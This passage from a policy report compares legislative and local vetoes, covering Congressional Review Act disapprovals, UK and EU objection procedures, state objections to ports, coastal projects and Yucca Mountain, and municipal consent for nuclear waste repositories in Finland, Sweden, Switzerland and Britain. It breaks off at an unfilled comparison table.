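Even in the busy years, Congress cancelled only a small share of regulations. Scacchi (2025) counted 91,730 rules submitted between March 1996 and June 2025, of which Congress had cancelled 36, or 0.04 percent. It had blocked 20 percent of the old reorganisation plans. The comparison is rough, because reorganisation plans attract more attention than routine regulations, but it fits the idea that Congress objects more often when it doesn't need the President's signature.

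Lawmakers have also stretched what counts as a rule. Nine of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 departed from the usual route, in which Congress cancels rules from an outgoing administration's final months, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Members of Congress can get around the time limit by asking the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, whether an older action was a rule that the agency should have submitted. If the office says yes, Congress can take up the action years later. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* therefore advises agencies to submit guidance documents and land orders when they issue them, so that the period for objecting begins.

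### Objections in Britain and the European Union

Parliaments elsewhere still have vetoes that need only one chamber. In Britain, ministers make most of their detailed regulations through statutory instruments, and about three-quarters of these follow the "negative" procedure. The minister signs the instrument into law, and either House then has 40 days, not counting longer breaks, to annul it.

The House of Commons has rejected six of these signed instruments since 1946, the last in 1979 (Fox and Fowler, 2021, *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*). In 2002, officials searching House of Lords records found only one outright rejection of a negative instrument, which concerned the rules for London elections in 2000 (Hansard, 2002). Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, said in a 2016 lecture that one House or the other had rejected 17 of the 170,000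 instruments of all kinds since 1950 (Hodder Education Magazines, *The dangers of delegated legislation*).

One reason is that the government normally has a majority in the Commons, and another is that it controls the timetable. Ministers laid over 800 signed negative instruments in the 2019–21 session. Members asked to debate 13 and got to debate eight, five of them after the 40-day period for objecting had ended. A vote against an instrument within that period obliges the government to revoke it, but Fox and Fowler think the effect of a late vote is unclear. So the government, which made the decision, can let the time for objecting expire by not scheduling a debate. The American rules that force a resolution onto the floor are meant to prevent this.

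In the European Union, a law can let the European Commission fill in or amend details through "delegated acts". Under the usual clause, a delegated act enters into force if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects in time. Either body must give reasons if it objects. The EU's AI Act includes such a clause, which covers changes to its list of high-risk uses, among other things.

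The Council needs a qualified majority to object, and Parliament needs more than half of all its members, so absences favour the Commission. From 2006 to 2016, Parliament vetoed five delegated acts and eight measures under an older procedure, while the Council vetoed two delegated acts and twelve of the older measures. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) puts this at under 0.8 percent of Parliament's files and 0.2 percent of the Council's.

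Kaeding and Stack argue that the vetoes can still be useful. An objection takes a lot of committee work, and the Commission wants to avoid a public defeat, so it has reason to make concessions in private first. This is plausible, and a good reason not to judge any veto by how often it is used. But the bargaining is private, and Kaeding and Stack don't measure how much the Commission concedes. The argument also depends on a credible threat. The Commission cannot veto an objection from Parliament, whereas a President with 34 loyal senators can veto one from Congress without being overridden, and so has much less reason to make concessions.

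### Cancelling a permission or a restriction

Suppose Congress wanted a say over an agency's decisions on Tarnex, an imaginary wood preservative. If the agency permits Tarnex and the President agrees, a rule that lets Congress disapprove the decision will almost never take the product off the market. A rule that requires Congress's approval could, but Congress would have to vote on every product, and any it didn't get to would stay off sale. The law would also need to guarantee a vote, because otherwise 41 senators could block a product by refusing to end debate.

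The approval rule has the opposite effect if the agency restricts Tarnex. The restriction lapses unless Congress votes to keep it, so a full calendar or a summer recess could put a dangerous product back on sale. A disapproval rule is safer here because the restriction holds while Congress does nothing. But it gives Congress less power than it seems to, because a President who wants the restriction gone can often tell the agency to lift it, and one who wants it kept can veto the disapproval. People who call for Congress to be able to override restrictions on AI models, as some did in 2026, would have to decide which rule they mean.

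Drafters should also be wary of copying the whole Congressional Review Act. It excludes rules of "particular applicability", which probably covers most decisions about one company's product, although recent Congresses have read its limits loosely. Its ban on reissuing a similar rule is a bigger problem. If Congress cancelled a restriction on one version of a product, the agency might be unable to restrict the next version, even with new evidence that it was more dangerous. An exception for new evidence would fix this with few drawbacks.

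## State vetoes over American ports, coasts and nuclear waste, 1972 to today

Between 1972 and 1982, Congress passed three laws that let a state object to a project federal officials want to allow. Under the Deepwater Port Act of 1974, the state's objection is final. Under the Coastal Zone Management Act of 1972, the Secretary of Commerce can override it, and under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress can. Congress overrode Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain in 2002, but no spent fuel is stored there yet.

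### A governor's final veto over offshore ports

A deepwater port is a terminal far enough out at sea for very large tankers, usually with a pipeline to the shore. Under the U.S. Code, the federal government cannot license one without the approval of the governor of each "adjacent coastal State", meaning any state that the pipeline reaches or that lies within 15 miles of the port. If a governor does not answer within 45 days of the last public hearing, that counts as approval.

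In May 2006 Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana vetoed the Main Pass Energy Hub, a planned terminal for liquefied natural gas. The design used seawater to warm the gas, which would have killed large numbers of fish eggs and larvae. The developer switched to a system that did not need the seawater, and Blanco approved the new design later that year. Because it could not appeal to anyone above her, the company had to give her what she wanted. (It never built the terminal, as cheap shale gas soon removed the reason to import.)

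The original Act let a state more than 15 miles from a planned port claim a final veto if the port threatened its coast at least as much as that of the state with the pipeline. Florida tried this over planned ports in the Gulf of Mexico and failed, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Florida Denied Adjacent Coastal State Status in Gulf Deepwater Ports Decision* recounts. Congress removed that route in December 2023. Although an oil slick can drift much further than 15 miles, states beyond that distance can now only send in their views.

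### Coastal objections and the Commerce Secretary

The Coastal Zone Management Act covers many more projects, from oil wells to private docks. Each coastal state writes rules for its shoreline and asks the federal government to approve them. Once the rules are approved, anyone who needs a federal permit for work that would affect the coast must certify that the work follows them. If the state objects, federal officials cannot issue the permit. If the state doesn't answer within six months, the law presumes that it agrees.

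The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who overrides the objection if the project fits the Act's objectives or national security requires it. In practice, the Secretary mostly weighs the national interest in the project against the damage to the coast and asks whether the applicant has a reasonable alternative. In November 1984, for example, the Secretary upheld California's objection to an Exxon drilling plan because Exxon could drill outside the thresher shark season.

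The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) listed the appeals up to December 2010 in *Appeals to the Secretary of Commerce Under the Coastal Zone Management Act* (2010):

| Outcome | Appeals |
|---|---|
| Secretary upheld the state's objection | 30 |
| Secretary overrode it | 13 |
| Secretary decided only part of the case | 1 |
| Appeal ended on procedural grounds | 33 |
| Applicant withdrew or the parties settled | 64 |
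| Total | 141 |

(NOAA's summary gives 14 overrides, but its list of cases shows 13, plus a 1984 ruling that left part of an Exxon case for later.)

States did much worse on energy projects than on anything else. In the 19 energy cases, the Secretary overrode the state nine times, upheld it nine times and issued the partial ruling once. In the other 25 cases, mostly about docks, piers and filling in wetlands, the Secretary overrode the state only four times. It makes some sense for a national official to leave projects like restaurant decks to the states, but this pattern makes a state's veto weakest against the projects that could do the most damage.

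Seven objections failed because the state had filed them late, and seven appeals failed because the applicant hadn't paid the fees. Other appeals took years. Mobil, for example, waited four years for a ruling on its drilling discharges off North Carolina, and lost because it had supplied too little information.

According to NOAA, states agreed to about 95 percent of the tens of thousands of projects they reviewed. That leaves at least a thousand cases in which they did not simply agree, but applicants filed only 141 appeals. Most of the other applicants presumably changed their plans or gave up. So the coastal veto probably has much more effect through negotiation than the number of appeals suggests, even though the federal government can override it.

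### How the nuclear law limited delay in Congress

The 1982 nuclear law gives the decision to Congress instead of a cabinet secretary. A state has 60 days to object, and its objection stands unless Congress approves the site within 90 days of session. On a reservation, only the tribe's governing body can object, and the U.S. Code expressly bars the state's governor and legislature from doing so.

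Because the state prevails if Congress does nothing, the site's opponents in Congress could win by wasting time. The drafters therefore blocked most of the usual ways to delay. The Act sets time limits for committees and for debate. It also fixes the wording of the resolution, leaving blanks for the place, the objector and the date, so nobody can add amendments. When a senator moves to take up the resolution, the Senate must vote on that motion without debate. If the motion fails, a senator can make it again.

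The House can debate the resolution for at most two hours and the Senate for at most ten. If the House passes its resolution first, the House text automatically replaces the Senate's identical text at the final vote, which avoids a second round of voting on the same sentence.

The weak point of these rules, stated in the U.S. Code, is that they are chamber rules, which either chamber may change at any time. They therefore protect a majority from its own committee chairs and from a filibustering minority, but they can't force a majority to vote on something it would rather avoid.

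The negotiators of 1982 were also lucky to drop the rule that a state's objection would lapse unless one chamber of Congress upheld it. (An earlier bill, summarized in the files of the NRC, the nuclear regulator, contained the same rule.) Less than six months after President Reagan signed the Act, the Supreme Court ruled against vetoes by a single chamber in *Chadha*. Under the dropped rule, a state's objection might well have become worthless before any state had used it.

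Another part of the U.S. Code applies the same procedure to federal sites for storing spent fuel temporarily.

### Congress chooses Nevada in 1987

The 1982 Act was meant to spread the burden. It required the Energy Department to study at least three sites for a first repository, and the President to recommend one site by March 1987 and a second by March 1990. The department and the President also had to consider regional balance in choosing later sites. If a state's veto stood, the President had a year to recommend another site.

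By 1986 the department had narrowed the first search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Hanford in Washington State and Deaf Smith County in Texas. It also suspended the search for a second site, which had upset many eastern states. In December 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had two of the 435 representatives. Geology and cost also influenced the choice, but people in Nevada still call the law the "Screw Nevada" bill.

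The same amendments repealed the President's duty to name another site after a successful veto. In some ways, this weakened Nevada's veto more than the override clause did. Under the original Act, a senator could support Nevada's objection and expect the President to propose another state within a year. After 1987, supporting the objection meant having no site at all, so a senator from a state with reactors would be voting to leave the spent fuel in that state.

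Congress also offered Nevada $10 million a year before the first fuel arrived and $20 million a year afterwards if the state signed an agreement giving up its right to object. Nevada never signed, but it was still entitled to some federal money, including payments equal to the taxes it could have charged if the repository had been an ordinary business.

Nevada tried to veto a site in 1989, before the President had recommended it. The legislature declared its disapproval and made it illegal to store high-level waste in the state, and state officials stopped processing the department's permits. A federal appeals court ruled the following year that Nevada could not veto a site before the President's recommendation, and that federal law overrode the state's ban.

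### The veto and the override in 2002

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham recommended Yucca Mountain on 14 February 2002, and President Bush passed the recommendation to Congress the next day. Governor Kenny Guinn of Nevada filed his objection on 8 April, eight days before the 60-day deadline. The House voted 306 to 117 on 8 May to overrule him.

The Act's fast-track rules let a supporter call up the resolution in the Senate without the majority leader's consent. This mattered a great deal because Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, opposed the site, and his deputy was Harry Reid of Nevada. The majority leader normally decides what the Senate debates, so under ordinary procedure Daschle could have kept the resolution off the floor until the 90 days ran out.

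The Senate voted 60 to 39 on 9 July to take up the resolution, then passed it by voice vote. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so supporters might have been able to end one, but with no votes to spare. Bush signed the resolution on 23 July.

### How the project stopped anyway

Nevada had already sued, and in July 2004 it won on one important point. The Environmental Protection Agency had set radiation limits for the repository that applied for 10,000 years. Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which had said that the largest doses might not come for hundreds of thousands of years. The D.C. Circuit threw out the 10,000-year limit, and the agency took until 2008 to finish a replacement that covered a million years.

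The Energy Department had planned to apply for a construction licence in December 2004. It missed that date, partly because of the ruling and partly because its documents weren't ready, and applied in June 2008. Nevada filed more than 200 objections with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The state also refused to supply water. The department needed a permanent right to use groundwater for construction, but Nevada's state engineer, who decides such requests, had denied its application in 2000. The engineer reasoned that the use could not be in the public interest, since state law banned the repository. The department sued and relied for a time on temporary supplies and storage tanks. The refusal alone would probably not have stopped a determined federal government, which could have asked Congress for the water.

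The loss of funding did stop the project. Reid became majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to end it. His administration cut the budget and moved in March 2010 to withdraw the licence application. A licensing board at the Commission refused the withdrawal, holding that the Act required a decision. But Congress provided no more money for the Energy Department's work on the repository after fiscal 2010, and the Commission shut down its review in 2011.

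Supporters of the site also won in court in August 2013, when the D.C. Circuit ordered the Commission to resume the review with the $11 million it still had. The Commission's staff finished their safety report in January 2015. They found that the design met nearly all the technical requirements but advised against authorising construction, because part of the environmental study was missing and the department still lacked the necessary land rights and the water rights that Nevada had refused in 2000.

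In each of three budgets during his first term, President Trump asked for about $120 million to restart licensing of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. Congress refused each time, and he dropped the idea in 2020. By August 2026 the site was "uncompleted and abandoned" (Patteson, 2026, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*).

The 1987 amendments still name Yucca Mountain as the only site, the 2002 resolution still approves it, and the House Manual for the current Congress still prints the override procedure. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the state's two senators planned to introduce a bill on 4 August 2026 to rule the site out permanently, and that this fits the White House's own plans. In October, *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* (Boger, 2026) reported that Representative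 Dina Titus and other Nevada Democrats had also reintroduced a bill to end the site's role as the sole repository.

### Was Nevada's veto worth anything?

Taken alone, the veto did very little. It delayed the choice of site by 98 days, from 16 April 2002, when it would have taken effect if Guinn had done nothing, to 23 July. The veto also worked against the state, because the override later shielded the choice from review in court.

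A defender of such vetoes could argue that the threat of one makes officials more careful about what they propose. This may be true under the coastal law, where a state can negotiate over the design of a pier. It is hard to see at Yucca Mountain, because Congress had already told the Energy Department to study nowhere else, so the department could not respond to the threat by choosing a more willing state.

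Still, Nevada got what it wanted, and other states have defeated projects after losing an override. The table follows six:

| Project | Override | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron's Destin Dome gas field, off Florida | Commerce Secretary, January 1993 | Florida objected again when Chevron wanted to start production. In 2002 the federal government agreed to buy back leases for $115 million. |
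| Lake Gaston water pipeline, from the Virginia–North Carolina border | Commerce Secretary, May 1994 | Virginia Beach built it and began receiving water around the start of 1998, despite North Carolina's opposition. |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Congress, July 2002 | Congress stopped funding the department's work after fiscal 2010. |
| Islander East gas pipeline, Connecticut | Commerce Secretary, May 2004 | Connecticut refused a water-quality certificate, a court upheld the refusal in 2008, and the developer never built the pipeline. |
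| Sparrows Point gas terminal, Maryland | Commerce Secretary, June 2008 | Maryland refused a water-quality certificate in 2009, and the developer later gave up. |
| WesternGeco's seismic surveys, off the Carolinas | Commerce Secretary, June 2020 | Federal permission to disturb whales and dolphins expired that November, before any survey had begun. |

South Carolina's objection to the seismic surveys was overridden on the same day as North Carolina's (Coastal States Organization, 2020). Only the Lake Gaston pipeline went ahead.

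This record overstates what a state can do. The table leaves out nine of the 13 coastal overrides in NOAA's list, six of them for oil exploration. A company can drill an exploratory well in a few months, which gives a state little time to find another way to stop it. Falling gas prices also hurt the Maryland terminal, and its developer might have dropped it even if it had received every permit.

The defeated projects all needed several more decisions after the override. In the Connecticut and Maryland cases, the state itself made one of them under the Clean Water Act, where the Commerce Secretary had no power to intervene. Yucca Mountain needed a licence, water, land, a railway and money from Congress every year for decades. Supporters had to win nearly every time, while opponents could stop work by winning one budget fight and then blocking new funding. Because an override settles only one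 question at one time, it helps a quick project much more than a slow one.

Nevada was also lucky that one of its senators, Harry Reid, rose to lead the Senate and that presidential candidates badly wanted to win the state. The lawsuits and the water dispute delayed the project long enough for these advantages to matter, but without Reid the funding might have continued. A state with less influence in Washington could run the same campaign and still end up with the repository.

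The outcome also harmed people whom arguments about state rights tend to leave out. The Energy Department had signed contracts to start collecting spent fuel from power companies in 1998, but it never did, and taxpayers have since paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages. The fuel remains at reactor sites in more than thirty states, and people living near those sites had no veto over keeping it there. A veto that stops a new facility can leave the old hazard in place, so whether the veto is better depends on how the two hazards compare.

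### Looking for states that say yes

The alternative is consent-based siting, in which the government asks for volunteers and a project cannot proceed until the host community agrees. If a community does not respond, the project cannot go ahead, and there is no veto for Congress to override. The federal government has tried this several times since 1987, usually without success.

The 1987 amendments created the office of Nuclear Waste Negotiator to find a state or tribe willing to take a repository or a storage site. The office offered study grants, and several counties and tribes applied. But a state could block a county that was willing, as Wyoming's governor did when he stopped Fremont County's application in 1992. The office closed in 1995 without a deal.

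Utah later blocked a plan by the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes to let a group of power companies store spent nuclear fuel on its reservation in Tooele County. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the project in February 2006 over the state's strong opposition. That September the Interior Department refused to approve the tribe's lease and the transport route, and the companies eventually gave up.

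In 2012 a presidential commission on nuclear waste recommended that the government seek consent from prospective hosts. One precedent was the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, a salt repository for waste from nuclear weapons work, which opened in 1999 with support from the nearby town of Carlsbad. New Mexico has no veto over the plant, but it issues one of the permits the plant needs. The Energy Department began a consent programme for spent reactor fuel under Obama, dropped it under Trump and revived it under Biden, but found no host.

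Companies meanwhile tried to build private storage sites in Texas and New Mexico, which had no statutory veto over them. Both states passed laws against the sites. Texas also sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2025 because it had not properly joined the licensing case. The Court did not decide whether the Commission could license such sites. A few months later it emerged that Holtec, the company behind the New Mexico site, had withdrawn because of the state's opposition. A state can apparently stop a storage site without a veto, at least when the company needs its cooperation.

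The second Trump administration has sought volunteer states on a larger scale. In January 2026 the Energy Department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste facilities with fuel factories and perhaps reactors and data centres. It received 28 applications from 26 states and signed memorandums with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, according to the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). The department estimated that a campus could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. A White House document leaked the day before expressed a wish to move past Yucca Mountain and store waste in willing states (Northey and Camacho, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, 2026).

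Some of the volunteers used to be opponents. Utah and Louisiana were on the department's list of possible repository states in 1983. Tennessee resisted a federal storage site at Oak Ridge until Congress cancelled it in 1987. Utah's proposed campus is in Tooele County, where the state had fought the Goshutes' project. The jobs and investment probably explain much of this change, along with the wish for more electricity. Spent fuel itself hasn't changed enough to explain it.

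It is less clear what the states have agreed to. The Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026) reported that all five finalist states had agreed to take waste from around the country in exchange for federal help. But the memorandums don't commit either side, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) notes. States would sign hosting agreements later, according to Nuclear News' *Five states named Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus finalists* (2026). The department lists "final disposition of used nuclear fuel" among the possible activities, yet none of the five governors quoted in its announcement used the word "waste". Bundling a disposal site with factories makes the site easier to accept, but it also lets a governor publicly agree to the factories and leave the site for later.

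On 1 December 2026 the department announced that Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma would move on to the next stage. The three states can now begin drafting host agreements, according to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026). The department did not name Louisiana or Idaho.

An environmental group, HEAL Utah, has already objected. In KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*, it said it did not want the state to become "the nation's dumping ground" and asked lawmakers to keep out other states' waste. Meanwhile, a Utah state senator has proposed a bill that could allow long-term waste storage and disposal at the campus.

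The host agreements will have to specify who can withdraw consent and until when. The governors of Tennessee and Oklahoma who signed the memorandums both leave office in January 2027, and a repository would need the support of many governors after them. If a state can withdraw at any time, the federal government risks losing billions on a half-built site. If it can't, the first signature matters far more than any later objection, and the state needs to understand what it is agreeing to before anyone has studied the site's geology.

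Congress would probably have to act too. The 1987 amendments bar the department from developing a repository for civilian fuel anywhere but Yucca Mountain, and from starting to build a federal storage site under the Act until the Commission has licensed a repository. The department originally hoped to have the first campus facilities running in about 2027, but its December announcement set no date for finishing the agreements.

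## Local vetoes over nuclear waste in Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain

Eurajoki in Finland and Östhammar in Sweden have agreed to take their countries' spent reactor fuel, although each could have refused. In Switzerland, voters in the canton of Nidwalden blocked a repository twice, and in England, Cumbria County Council ended a search in 2013. Advocates of consent-based siting often cite the Nordic cases as evidence that people agree more readily when they know they can refuse. They may be right, but both Nordic municipalities also had reactors, local tax income and suitable rock.

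### Finland's final veto for municipalities

Finland's 1987 law required a company to get political approval before it spent much on engineering. The company applied for a "decision-in-principle", and the government decided whether the project served the "overall good of society" (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, *Nuclear Energy Act*, 1987, translated text). STUK, the radiation safety regulator, gave a preliminary opinion. The project also needed the host municipality's support. If the council refused or never answered, the project failed, and nobody could override the council.

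If the council and the government both agreed, the decision went to Parliament, which could reverse it or leave it in force but could not amend it, according to STUK's guide *Before construction of nuclear facility*. This protected the municipality as well as the company, because Parliament could not raise the amount of waste above what the council had accepted.

Posiva, owned by two power companies, studied four municipalities in the 1990s and chose Eurajoki, where the Olkiluoto reactors stand. The council voted 20 to 7 in favour of the project in January 2000. The government approved it that December, and Parliament upheld the government's decision by 159 to 3 in May 2001.

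Such a lopsided vote could suggest that Parliament's role was a formality, but its record on reactors shows otherwise. In 1993 members voted by 107 to 90 to cancel a reactor that the government had approved. In December 2014 they upheld a Russian-supplied reactor at Pyhäjoki by only 115 to 74, as The Star's *Finland parliament approves Russian-supplied nuclear plant* (2014) reported. (The Finnish company behind it cancelled the contract in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.)

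Eurajoki's veto applied only to the decision-in-principle. When the power companies planned more reactors, Posiva needed another decision-in-principle, and the council's support, to dispose of the extra spent fuel. But the council had no veto over the construction licence of 2015 or the operating licence that followed. The main check at those stages was STUK, which had to be satisfied before the government could let Posiva operate.

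Posiva applied for the operating licence in December 2021, and the ministry asked STUK, the regulator, for its opinion by the end of 2023. The ministry then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). STUK reported on 4 August that the facility met the safety requirements. The wait delayed Posiva by more than two years, but a missed deadline never gave it the right to start operating, whereas before 1962 one could give an American drug company the right to start selling a drug.

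On 22 October 2026 the government granted the licence, the first in the world for a spent fuel repository. It lets Posiva bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium at Onkalo, in about 3,300 canisters. In August the company had drilled the first hole for a canister, 8.4 metres deep (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*, 2026).

Onkalo still can't take fuel until STUK has inspected the finished facility. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) puts the expected start of disposal in the first half of 2027, but Posiva has given no detailed timetable.

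### Parliament gives up its vote

On the day of the Pyhäjoki vote in 2014, Parliament also asked the government to consider a general revision of the nuclear law, according to Industrial Info's *Finland green lights Hanhikivi nuclear project*. The eventual revision removes Parliament's own power to decide. Members passed it on 17 June 2026 by 126 to 61, with 12 absent (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

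Under the new Act, the government makes a more general decision-in-principle that does not settle the site, and Parliament only receives it as a report. The ministry decides alone on nuclear power plants with a heat output of up to 50 megawatts. The government wants to speed up projects and reduce the risk for investors.

Municipalities keep their veto, but at a later stage. A company cannot apply for a construction licence until the host municipality supports the project, according to *Betänkande EkUB 21/2026 rd* (2026) by the parliamentary committee on economic affairs (Ekonomiutskottet). The committee adds that a municipality could block a plant even without this veto, because only the municipality can adopt the required zoning plan.

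In the debate, printed in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 67/2026 rd* (2026), Minja Koskela of the Left Alliance argued that the government should not bypass Parliament when judging society's interest, because Parliament represents the whole of society. She also disliked the loss of local statements at the first stage. But the 61 votes against the law are a poor measure of support for her view. The Social Democrats who spoke liked most of the bill and opposed it because it no longer banned nuclear explosives.

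If the municipal council decides at a later stage, it will know more about the plant and its site. But by then the government will have endorsed the project and the company will have spent more on it, so a refusal will be harder. One section of the Act deals with this kind of problem. Under section 326 of Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), if the government refuses an operating licence only because a finished plant does not serve the overall good of society, the state must pay reasonable compensation for the direct costs of building it. That is fair to the company, but it gives ministers a strong reason never to refuse a licence on this ground.

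Eurajoki's council voted in 2000 on Finnish waste, but the new law will let companies bring foreign nuclear waste to Finland for treatment and temporary storage, with the government's permission. The committee mentions Posiva's packaging plant as a possible site. Burying foreign waste stays illegal, apart from small amounts, and the committee supported that ban mainly because it helps public acceptance. But it also wants a future review of the import rules. If a later parliament lifted the ban, it would be relying on goodwill that the town had extended to Finnish waste.

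### Sweden's veto and the exception for national importance

Sweden gives its municipalities a weaker veto. The government can permit a nuclear facility only if the municipal council agrees, but the Environmental Code lets it override a refusal for a few kinds of project that are exceptionally important to the country. These include nuclear waste repositories but not reactors. The government cannot override a refusal if another site would be more suitable, or if another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept the project. Parliament added the override in 1990, and no government has used it to impose a repository.

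For years, Sweden's local veto did not help find a waste site. In the early 1980s the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, drilled test holes around the country without first looking for willing hosts. People near Kynnefjäll, a hill in western Sweden, responded by guarding the road to it from 1980 to 2000.

In 1992 SKB switched to inviting municipalities to volunteer for a preliminary study. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, accepted and then held referendums on whether to continue. In Storuman 71 percent voted no in 1995, and in Malå 54 percent voted no in 1997, and SKB left both. It then concentrated on municipalities with nuclear plants and their neighbours. Varberg, which has the Ringhals reactors, declined to take part. Tierp, next to Östhammar, narrowly rejected test drilling in 2002, while Östhammar and Oskarshamn, both with reactors, allowed it.

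In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn because Forsmark's rock was drier and had fewer fractures. That year SKB and its owners also agreed to fund local development worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with about three-quarters to go to Oskarshamn. This unusual arrangement was clever because it made the money look less like a payment for accepting the waste.

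Östhammar's council did not commit itself until experts had examined the design. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB could settle doubts about corrosion of the copper canisters. Östhammar then called off a local referendum planned for that March. SKB submitted more evidence, and on 13 October 2020 the council voted 38 to 7 in favour. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022, and SKB broke ground three years later.

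If Östhammar had refused, the government might not have been able to use the override. Oskarshamn had also volunteered, so ministers would have had to argue that the site there was unsuitable, even though SKB had studied it for years as a serious candidate. The clause applies most clearly when no municipality in the country is willing, but using it would then also be hardest politically.

On 11 June 2026 Sweden's parliament removed the municipal veto over uranium extraction and processing, but the change does not cover waste repositories. The mining company District Metals, which has projects in Sweden, welcomed the change in a statement quoted in nuclear-news' *A flurry of nuclear developments in Sweden* (2026). Uranium mines will now follow largely the same permit rules as mines for other metals.

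### A veto that councils use often

Swedish municipalities have used their veto over wind power far more often than the one over nuclear waste. Since 2009, large wind farms have needed the host municipality's consent. The council doesn't have to give reasons, and there is normally no override. Westander, a consultancy that works with the wind industry, found that municipal vetoes stopped roughly three-quarters of the turbines in cases decided in 2021. Counting turbines gives large wind farms more weight, but the figure also leaves out projects that companies dropped early because they expected a refusal.

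The veto is more costly because a council can use it after a company has spent years on bird surveys and noise studies, or can reverse its position after an election. In 2022 the government proposed making municipalities decide early and keep to their decision, but parliament rejected the bill.

Money is probably a large part of the explanation. The Swedish state collects the property tax on wind turbines, so a municipality gets the noise and the altered view but not the revenue. Finnish municipalities can also block wind farms, through zoning, but they keep the property tax. Finland's wind capacity more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. The countries differ in other ways, including how many people live near good sites, but the comparison suggests that a local veto doesn't have to stop an industry if the host municipality benefits.

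When local vetoes are final, a high refusal rate also matters much less for a repository than for wind farms or data centres, because a country needs only one repository but many of the others. Suppose that each municipality has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. A wind company that needs consent for each site will lose about 80 percent of its projects. But a waste company that approaches eight municipalities, the number in which SKB carried out preliminary studies, needs only one to agree, and the probability of at least one yes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. The true figure would be lower because real municipalities influence each other.

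### Switzerland takes the veto away

Swiss planners' preferred site for their less radioactive waste was Wellenberg, a mountain in the small canton of Nidwalden. The project needed both a federal licence and the canton's permission to use the ground beneath the mountain. Nidwalden put the permission to its voters, who rejected the repository in June 1995, with about 52 percent against.

The developers then split the project into steps. They asked only for permission to dig an exploratory tunnel, and promised that voters could still refuse the repository later. In September 2002 the voters said no again, and opposition grew to nearly 58 percent. This result counts against the view that a secure veto makes people more willing to take a first step.

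The federal parliament responded by removing the canton's power. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, in force since 2005, a repository needs only federal permits. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, grants a general licence, which parliament must approve. Opponents then have 100 days to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a national referendum. If they fall short, the licence stands.

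The host canton now takes part in preparing the decision, and the government must accommodate its concerns as long as this doesn't restrict the project disproportionately. But the canton can no longer stop the project by itself. Nidwalden has about half a percent of the Swiss population, so even a unanimous vote there would hardly affect the result of a national vote.

A reasonable argument for this change is that all Swiss voters had used the electricity, and the waste has to go somewhere in a small country with few suitable rock formations. The new rule's weakness is that a national majority has an obvious interest in putting the waste in someone else's canton. Nagra, the Swiss waste company, applied in November 2024 to build a repository at Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, and a national vote is unlikely before about 2031. Until then, nobody can say whether Switzerland has resolved the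 dispute or only postponed it.

### Cumbria refuses after two boroughs agree

In 2008, Britain invited communities to volunteer to host nuclear waste and promised that they could withdraw until late in the process. The promise was in a policy paper, not a statute. Only the county of Cumbria and two of its boroughs, Copeland and Allerdale, came forward. Copeland contains Sellafield, where most of the country's high-level waste is already stored.

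The government had agreed that the search would continue in an area only if both the borough and the county wanted it to. On 30 January 2013, Copeland Borough Council's executive voted in favour by 6 to 1 and Allerdale's by 5 to 2, but Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted against by 7 to 3, which ended the search.

The county gave several reasons, including the geology, possible damage to the Lake District's reputation, and the fact that the right to withdraw was not yet in law. Ministers had said they intended to legislate, but the county was not prepared to rely on that. Of all the evidence from these countries, the county's concern about withdrawal fits best with the idea that credible vetoes encourage consent, because a council that doubts it can refuse later has a good reason to refuse now.

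The county council was also more hostile to the search than its residents were. A 2012 Ipsos MORI poll found 68 percent support for continuing the search in Copeland, 51 percent in Allerdale and 50 percent in the rest of Cumbria. Supporters outnumbered opponents in all three areas, though opponents may well have felt more strongly.

Britain began again in 2018 with a policy that requires a test of local opinion, such as a referendum, before anyone can build a repository. Councils can pull out before that test. East Riding of Yorkshire did so in February 2024, within weeks of the announcement that part of its area was taking part, and Lincolnshire withdrew in June 2025. That left two candidate areas, both in the former borough of Copeland.

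### Does a veto make people more willing to agree?

The main decisions in the four countries were these:

| Host and year | Who could refuse | Existing nuclear site | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
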